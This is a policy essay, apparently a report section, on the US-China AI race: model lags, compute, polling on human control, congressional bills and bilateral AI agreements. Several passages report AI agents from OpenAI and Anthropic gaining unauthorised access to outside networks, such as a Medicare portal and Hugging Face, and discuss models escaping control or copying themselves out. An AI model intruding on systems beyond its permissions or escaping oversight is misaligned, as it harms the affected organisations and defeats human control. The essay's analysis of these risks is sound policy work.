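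*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match scores that closed models have already reached. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so nationality alone does not explain the lag. Some of it may reflect the difference between open and closed models.

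Other measures put the average lag at between three and ten months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found open models about 4.4 months behind in the length of tasks they can complete. Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* put the average at three months on its general capability index, although Mozilla's September edition gives Epoch's figure as four. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure may be the better guide to general ability. All of these estimates leave out unreleased models.

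The American lead in computing power (compute) is much larger than its lead in research. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates the compute advantage at about nine to one and considers it worth several years, compared with a few months for the research lead. Compute determines how many experiments a country's researchers can run and how many AI systems it can put to work, so the advantage matters even if both countries' models are equally good.

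Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety rules. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The MMLU result exaggerates the convergence, because two models that both score near the maximum cannot be far apart. The American lead has remained small since then but has not disappeared.

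A short lead could also become more valuable. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model 4.4 months ahead can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival can. If the doubling time halved, the same lead would allow tasks about three times as long. The best reply to Abiri is that a few months might be enough during rapid recursive self-improvement. The winner's advantage therefore depends heavily on how fast AI comes to automate AI research, which today's benchmark gaps don't measure.

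### Whether control measures cost the lead

Announcing a 2025 hearing on the AI race, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That year, OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could hurt the economy and national security. Companies had an obvious interest in making this argument, which is a reason to check it but doesn't make it false. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how they promoted the story of a race with China, including through a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Trump that America "must win the AI war".

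Abiri replies that good rules often speed up innovation. Firms in a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision got authorisation 40% faster than usual. After the US Congress reformed drug review, partly by charging companies fees, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. But these cases compare good regulation with worse regulation, while advocates of speed compare regulation with none. Abiri also concedes that the Dodd-Frank financial reforms cost American banks over $50 billion a year. The evidence shows that the design of a rule matters, but it doesn't show that an AI company could wait for a safety test without losing time.

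Parrack's evidence is more directly relevant. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A company that avoided such setbacks by working more steadily might lose little time overall. This is plausible for precautions that prevent these setbacks, but less so for rules meant only to slow the growth of AI capabilities, as some of the precautions now under discussion are.

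### The lead as a budget of time

Even if control measures do slow development, a country that is ahead can use part of its lead for them. Amodei told ChinaTalk in an interview that if the United States were two years ahead, perhaps it could spend six months of that on safety. Amodei called the argument that China would overtake a country that slowed itself down "absolutely correct", and said export controls (legal limits on giving foreigners access to goods, software or technology) could create the necessary lead.

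If the United States leads China by four months and China keeps up its pace, American companies can stop for four months or work at half speed for eight before they lose the lead. Either way, they reach dangerous capabilities four months later than they would have. The delay could be longer if China also slows down because it has less to copy. For example, if American companies worked at half speed and this reduced China's pace to three quarters of what it was, the lead would last 16 months and the delay would be eight months.

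Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Bauschard reports that Amodei also thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Published estimates put that lead at three to ten months, which is shorter than the extra year or two, so the plan needs a larger unpublished lead, a China that slows down as well, or some other American advantage. Its later steps include coordination with China, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wants to keep export controls in place.

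Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the shortfall is far greater. Lifland argues that developers need many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

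They are closer on China than this suggests. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. They disagree mainly about alignment research. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. If he is right, no realistic lead would give them enough time to finish the work, and a purely domestic slowdown is a weak final plan.

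The delay from domestic measures could still be shorter than the lead. Lifland estimates that requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model in AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. Even Raschka's estimate of a 93-day lead is longer than that. AI that could do nearly all white-collar work would be delayed by 3.5 to 5 months, which would use up most of the lead or exceed it on the shorter estimates. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they give a rough idea of how much delay a modest rule might cause.

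Parrack responds to the shortfall by treating compute as a second source of time. A country can use up a head start only once, but a compute advantage can keep providing extra time for as long as it lasts. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast with equally capable AI. The American lab could instead match its counterpart's pace with about 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

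The difficulty is how long the United States could slow down before China caught up. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Export controls slow that access but do not guarantee that China stays behind. Abiri notes that DeepSeek trained its 2025 model on restricted chips for a reported $6 million, though its total development costs were probably much higher. Parrack considers the objection that China might also pool its compute in a single project while American companies divided theirs. The American advantage in compute allows a longer slowdown than the three-month figure implies, but probably not the many years that Lifland has in mind unless the controls hold up very well.

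### Whether defeat would be worse

A country with little time to spare could still slow down and accept a greater risk of defeat, but American officials mostly reject that tradeoff. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September, he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

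The Pentagon stated a version of this view in a January 2026 memo (Department of War, 2026), which orders leaders of its main AI projects to demonstrate progress every month and give users a first version within six months. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* quotes the memo's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment can mean faults much milder than loss of control, so the memo does not necessarily accept a serious risk of catastrophe. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which the side defending the current strategy argued more generally that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk and that the country cannot wait for proper legislation.

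Rendall and colleagues object that America could race and still lose, and that racing adds the risks of war and of losing control of AI. AI capability is hard to measure, so both sides might enter a crisis confident of winning. A country that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might strike early or hand launch decisions to machines. The more racing raises the risk of war, the less added risk of losing control a government should accept. If racing cuts the chance of defeat by ten percentage points but raises the chance of war by three, a government that considers defeat, war and loss of control equally bad should race only if doing so raises the chance of losing control by less than seven points.

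Amodei's reply starts from the same fear of losing control. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei argues that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are preventing and, if they avoided an alignment failure, could dominate democracies militarily. On this view, the careful country reduces both dangers by staying ahead.

This is a better argument than Bessent's, but it assumes that American developers really are more careful. Amodei himself writes in his essay that incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Being first also would not stop China from building an unsafe system a few months later. The United States would have to use those months to build defences, win China's agreement or force it to stop.

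The second and fourth premises are also in tension. An AI system that could cancel a nuclear deterrent would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control. Bauschard accuses Amodei of overlooking this by warning that AI systems could escape control but treating the same systems as obedient tools of the state when he discusses China. An AI system too weak to threaten its owner's survival is also less likely to bring lasting dominance, which weakens the reason to race. The case for speed is strongest if AI proves powerful enough to decide a great-power contest but still easy to control.

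### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Wang proposed a different response to a rival's bid for dominance. A country that fears such a bid can sabotage it instead of trying to win the race. It might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if those fail, attack data centres or their power supply. If each great power expects the others to do this, none can count on completing its bid. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already describes the great powers' situation.

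China has a plausible motive to act against an American lead in AI. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. The warning also shows how deterrence could fail, because a threat meant to prevent a race might start a war.

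The threat of sabotage deters a country from racing only if the country expects worse treatment when it races than when it holds back. In the first payoff table from Abraham and colleagues' model, a country gains one point by accelerating while its rival is cautious. If it would lose five points from sabotage, a 25% chance of sabotage is enough to outweigh that gain. But if its rival can't tell racing from ordinary progress, and the country faces a 20% chance of sabotage even when it holds back, racing adds only five percentage points of risk. The added expected loss is a quarter of a point, so racing is again the better choice. Deterrence therefore requires good intelligence about rivals, which is difficult to get for AI because capability can't be counted like missiles and recursive self-improvement has no obvious starting point.

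To deter a rival, sabotage must also do enough damage. OpenAI's accidents in 2026 set it back by weeks to months, and it remained a leading developer. A country would probably need many cyberattacks with similar effects to stop a rival. Bombing data centres would do more lasting harm, but a government might doubt that its nuclear-armed rival would risk it. The most credible threats may therefore be too weak to stop a determined country. The fear of sabotage could still make governments more cautious and more willing to negotiate, but it looks like a poor substitute for an agreement. It also doesn't address the risk that a company loses control of a model without any bid for dominance.

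### Where security and control agree

Protecting model weights from theft serves advocates of both speed and control. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal weights, copy secret methods or distil American models by training new ones on their outputs. The leading labs are not on track to secure themselves against a hostile state, judging by a 2024 RAND study that Parrack cites. Every estimate of how much time the lead provides depends on fixing this, because a successful theft could eliminate that time overnight.

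Theft is just as bad for control, because the thief can strip out a model's safeguards and the developer can't shut the copy down. Some defences against theft also help contain the AI system itself. A strict limit on how much data can leave a data centre makes it harder for a spy to take the weights and for a model to copy itself elsewhere. Such defences take time to build, so security is also a reason to pace development. But better defences make a rival's project harder to watch and attack, which is a problem for anyone who relies on sabotage.

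Security agencies also have reason to worry about AI agents that escape their developers' control. Parrack recounts how OpenAI's agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a state parks app in Australia, and the company notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity. Government network operators have to repair an intrusion whether a foreign spy or a runaway agent caused it.

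Biological weapons are another shared concern. Abiri warns that advanced models could guide small groups through work that once required a state laboratory, and wants to keep checks such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing models for dangerous capabilities. A country that abandoned those checks to move faster would make its own population easier to attack, even if it stayed ahead of China.

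## How far American voters and politicians agree on control

Most American voters, including most Republicans, tell pollsters that people should be able to shut AI down and that they would accept slower progress for safety. Some officials put staying ahead of China above everything else, but few voters choose that priority when pollsters offer it. By early December 2026, Congress had still passed none of the main bills on controlling frontier models.

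### Support for control in principle

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. In it, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch (88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans), and 6% disagreed. The survey also found that 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it (87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans). Similarly, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control (84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans). The parties differed by five points or less on each question.

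These figures probably overstate how firm the support is. Some people agree with almost any statement in a poll, especially on a subject they have rarely thought about. Respondents could also agree with the off-switch statement without considering whether a switch would slow development or who would hold it. The statement about Congress combines two claims, so someone who fears losing control of AI but distrusts Congress has no good answer.

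The respondents came from opt-in web panels of people who had signed up to take surveys, and the stated margin of error of 4.2 points does not cover any difference between these volunteers and other voters. The institute also has an advocacy arm, which gives it an interest in reporting high numbers. However, it publishes its full question wording, and when it paid the pollster YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023, the results were similar.

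A poll with a better sample found much the same. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, which used a randomly selected panel. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. This question didn't mention a tradeoff either, but the result shows that the institute's panel doesn't explain the broad support.

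Voters may not all mean the same thing by control. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents. Someone who wants AI "under human control" may therefore be thinking of misuse by criminals or companies, which an off switch can help stop only if the right people control it.

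The 82% figure doesn't amount to support for a ban either. The AI Policy Institute also asked people to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred the standards by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative to the ban was no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. Many of the people who want proof of control before companies build smarter-than-human AI would evidently let them build the next model under rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, which offered four options for the pace of development, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on another September poll, in which Americans likewise wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

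### Questions that name a cost

Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report answers to a more demanding question from 2025. Gallup asked it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology, so safety campaigners did not design the question to favor their views. Eighty percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and the rest were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, as did 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents.

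In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% of respondents must therefore have wanted both the rules and the lead. They may think the country can accept some delay, as Amodei does, or they may not have connected the two questions. Gallup asked about slower development, a milder consequence than falling behind China, and did not say which rules it meant.

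*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. This result is harder to dismiss because the question included the main argument for speed and the pollsters drew their sample at random from a voter file. Still, some respondents may have chosen caution because they believed the United States would stay ahead anyway.

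Support also remained high in 2026, after much more public argument about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May in which voters put protecting the public ahead of innovation by 80% to 19%.

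The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) tested whether people keep their opinions after hearing the other side's case. Researchers gave 1,202 adults a briefing and then the strongest arguments for and against several proposals, which experts from both camps had checked. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the warning that too much caution would hurt innovation, while 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. Afterwards, 79% supported a mandatory government test before certain AI programs go into use, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. These programs make decisions about things like medical care, loans and hiring, so the result is better evidence of how durable support for testing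 is than of views on frontier models in particular. This sample also came from opt-in panels.

These questions don't measure how much delay or extra risk of defeat voters would accept to reduce the risk of losing control. A voter who would accept a six-month delay might refuse to let China lead by two years. The closest evidence comes from the AP-NORC poll, which had people rate several goals separately. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about half rated promoting innovation as highly important and slightly fewer rated competing with China that way, compared with eight in ten for human control. People can rate a goal lower and still be unwilling to sacrifice it, but these ratings are far from Bessent's view that nothing else would matter if China won.

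### Where agreement ends

Democrats and Republicans disagree more about the pace of AI and about other countries than about control itself. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. YouGov found a smaller gap in July, 68% to 56%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said in early 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

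The sharpest division is over whether to work with other countries. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while the same share of Republicans favoured acting alone. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Republicans supported export controls, compared with 61% of Democrats.

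| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | Vigers and Lall |
| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Put export controls on AI | 61% | 72% | AI Policy Institute |
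| Develop AI with a broad coalition of allies | 58% | 30% | Vigers and Lall |
| Coordinate with other countries | about 60% | about 40% | Balara |

The AI Policy Institute's sample included only about 339 Republicans, so the five-point gap on the off switch could easily be chance, and the 11-point gap on export controls is barely large enough to take seriously. The AP-NORC poll found a similar partisan difference on rivalry, however, with Republicans more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries like China highly important.

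Republican reluctance to coordinate depends partly on the partners and the purpose. In the Gallup survey, only 19% of Republicans wanted the United States to develop AI alone, and more of them preferred working with either a large or a small group of allies. The Maryland researchers asked about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control. Most respondents were convinced by the argument that limits on the United States could give its enemies an upper hand, but 74% still favoured working towards the treaty, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Republicans who dislike coordination in general may thus support a specific agreement on a specific danger. None of these polls asked about a joint slowdown with China, so it is unknown whether that support would extend to one.

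Age divides voters too, but the direction differs between polls. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 expressed more concern than people over 60. Differences in samples and wording may explain the reversal, so neither poll is a good basis for general claims about young voters.

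Voters also disagree about who should be in charge of AI. When Fox News asked in December 2025 who should regulate it, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. When the AI Policy Institute offered only two options, respondents preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. But another Fox News poll found that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and in the Quinnipiac poll 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. More respondents in the Gallup survey wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety (72%) than wanted the government (48%) or the companies themselves (37%) to do it.

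### Allies across party lines

The best-known cross-party appeal for control is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The statement soon had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and major political figures from left and right. A poll released with the statement found that about two in three American adults opposed creating superintelligence at least until it is proven safe and controllable.

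Critics including the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement did not explain how to carry out a moratorium. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that a declaration of shared aims can motivate people to work out the details. Both points seem right. The lack of detail made it easy for political opponents to sign without agreeing on who would enforce a moratorium, against whom, or what to do about China, which are questions legislators have to settle.

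Members of Congress from both parties have tried. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, describe four bipartisan efforts under way in September:

- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make large frontier developers publish safety frameworks that address catastrophic risk. Their bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years.
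- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control.
- Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require a "kill switch" in powerful frontier models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.
- Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were preparing a bill to make frontier developers guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight.

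Other proposals went further or came from one side only. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) also mentions a push by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, and says that senators expected none of the bills to move. The bipartisan bills differ on which agency should be in charge, a split that the polls only hint at. Trahan wants the Commerce Department, not the national security agencies, to be responsible for AI safety, and wants the work done in public view. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, and Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security. Lawmakers who all want a way to stop dangerous AI can still vote against each other's bills because they distrust the agency that would get the power.

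In November, Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer launched a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Whitesides, 2026) says the caucus will back bipartisan bills and convene developers, experts and officials to brief members after serious AI incidents. It cites the Hugging Face intrusion and three cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Counting the co-chairs, eight of the 29 members at launch were Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considers the Republican presence notable because the White House had so firmly opposed regulating AI. A caucus cannot pass legislation, but it may help members agree on one bill.

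### The leaders who held back

House Speaker Mike Johnson was the most prominent opponent of quick action in Congress. When leading AI companies endorsed a slowdown in September, some House Democrats asked him to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports. Johnson agreed that AI needed "some guardrails" but resisted what he called an emergency moratorium. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports three reasons he gave: the country could lose its edge over China, the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be, and Congress knew less about the technology than the companies did. Johnson told the companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to.

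This advice does not address the companies' wish for common rules that would let them slow down together. A speaker who waits for the companies to agree on those rules also lets any one of them delay legislation by disagreeing.

Thune was more open to a law. Asked about existential threats, he said there were potentially consequential risks and that guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me", but he called for a light touch and stressed the race with China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted decisive action to slow the pace of development. But at the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

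On 29 September, Democratic Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a recorded vote but can be blocked by any one senator. Republican Senator Ted Cruz objected, so the attempt failed without showing whether a majority supported the bill. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable standards and access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Companies would have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety but thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state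 AI laws.

President Trump's public position softened only a little that month. In mid-September, he called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two weeks later, after a lunch with technology executives, he signed a joint commitment with them. The commitment made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and included the line "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". When asked why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, Trump said they were "outstanding people".

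The post and the commitment are compatible because the commitment relies on companies to regulate themselves and leaves any law for later. Both fall far short of the binding standards most Republican voters say they want.

### Why broad support has produced little law

Voters who want AI regulation may not base their vote on it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans favoured more AI regulation, up six points since December 2025, and only 12% favoured less. Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still ranked it below issues such as inflation and the economy. A member of Congress can ignore this majority fairly safely if most of the people in it choose candidates on other grounds. Until mid-September, much of Washington's AI debate was also about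 data centres and electricity bills, and politicians can respond to public anger over those without addressing frontier models.

Neither party had much to gain from the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more on it and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither to do a good job. In an April Fox News poll, 51% of voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. When the Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues, answers were least polarised on AI regulation. Low polarisation makes compromise easier, but it also means fewer voters reward or punish a party over AI.

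The main legislative bargain is also difficult. Cruz and the administration want a federal law to override state laws, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding them if the federal standard is too weak. In the AI Policy Institute's polling, 50% of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation, 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and only 16%, the figure the institute emphasises, would bar states from regulating AI. Most voters might therefore accept a trade like the one in the Obernolte–Trahan bill if they thought the federal rules were strong enough. The dispute over state laws seems to come more from politicians and organised groups than from public pressure.

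Lobbying probably matters, though the evidence is thin. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, accuses technology executives of writing the laws that regulate them and of funding politicians through political action committees. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes his prediction that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it". Massie knows Congress well, but his accusation does not show that donations changed anyone's position. Researchers cannot easily compare donations with votes when leaders have not brought the main bills to a vote. Massie's complaint also suggests that lobbying might lead to a weak law rather than no law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the Obernolte–Trahan draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition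 from civil society and labour groups as well as industry.

The November election removed one obstacle, since Democrats will take control of both the House and the Senate in January. The result is weak evidence of a mandate on AI, given how voters ranked the issue, although Sanders said it had become a major campaign issue all over the country. Democrats will also have to agree among themselves. Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while Whitesides wants targeted rules and calls the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one. Whitesides's position is closer to what most voters choose when pollsters offer both approaches.

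Supporters of AI controls will need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. In the House that is 290 votes if every member votes, so even a comfortable Democratic majority would need dozens of Republicans. A bill that Trump would sign would need far fewer Republican votes, but it would probably have to include limits on state laws and assurances that the rules would not help China catch up.

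## What governments have agreed about human control

American legislators who fear that domestic rules would help China can reasonably ask what China has promised in return. By December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, set up a channel for AI incidents and leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people, but neither had agreed to develop AI more slowly.

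The form of a statement affects how strongly it shows agreement. A shared text contains words that every party accepted, while a readout is one government's summary of a meeting. If both sides' readouts include the same point, neither side can easily deny it later, but if only one does, the other side can say that it agreed to nothing. An official's remark in an interview is even weaker evidence of agreement.

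### Two early statements

At a summit in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union (EU). The declaration warns that substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse of AI or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. The countries resolved to identify shared risks and develop policies to address them, but the declaration allows national approaches to differ and sets no limits on AI development.

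The summit's most useful results were the body Britain founded, now called AISI, and the expert report the countries commissioned, which became Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report*. The political agreement was less durable. China signed the closing statement at the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no joint document, but both governments included the statement in their official accounts of the meeting. It restated existing US policy, since the 2022 US nuclear review had promised to keep a human "in the loop". It was a bigger step for China, which had not joined a similar pledge by the United States, Britain and France in 2022.

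The nuclear statement covers only the final decision. An AI system could still analyse radar data, conclude that missiles were on the way and recommend a response to a president with ten minutes to decide. In 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that Trump and Xi might move towards more detailed talks on the statement. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) urged Trump to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons and hand the details to working-level experts.

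In February 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI at a summit in Spain, but the United States and China declined to sign, according to an opinion article in RealClearWire (2026). The article argued that none of the 35 had the computing power or data to cause a global catastrophe.

### From Beijing to the White House

China raised AI as a possible area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS found that no discussions had followed by early May 2026. Later that month, the two leaders met in Beijing and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

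Bessent said in an interview that the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). A country that is ahead can discuss safety without appearing to beg its rival to slow down. His remark implies that Washington might lose interest in talking if its lead disappeared, which is when each side would be most tempted to cut corners on safety.

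Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported from a Chinese commerce ministry briefing that the first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. It was the first AI dialogue within the trade talks, but American and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. The trade talks meet regularly, which may help the dialogue survive, but either side could now withhold cooperation on AI safety to get a better deal on tariffs.

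Xi then went to Washington for a state visit. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that superintelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi said publicly that day that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to ensure that AI development is "always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026), which is hard to reconcile with Trump's account.

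The United States and China published separate accounts of what they had agreed. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House as saying that a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" would discuss risks and benefits and meet again by November, and that the countries would open a communication channel for SI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) confirms both and adds that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

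The two governments' accounts use different names for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the English version of China's release uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference matters because, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it is unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

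If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital network during a test, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a quick warning from Washington could help the hospital and reassure Beijing that the intrusion was not an attack. But Washington would have to admit that an American company had lost track of its system, and might reveal what that system could do. Without a definition of an incident, officials could decide that the break-in did not count as one.

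The administration also set a limit on where the talks could lead. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This leaves room for an agreement between two countries but makes an international body to monitor it less likely.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The two governments gave different accounts of what the leaders said about AI, and Bessent's went furthest.

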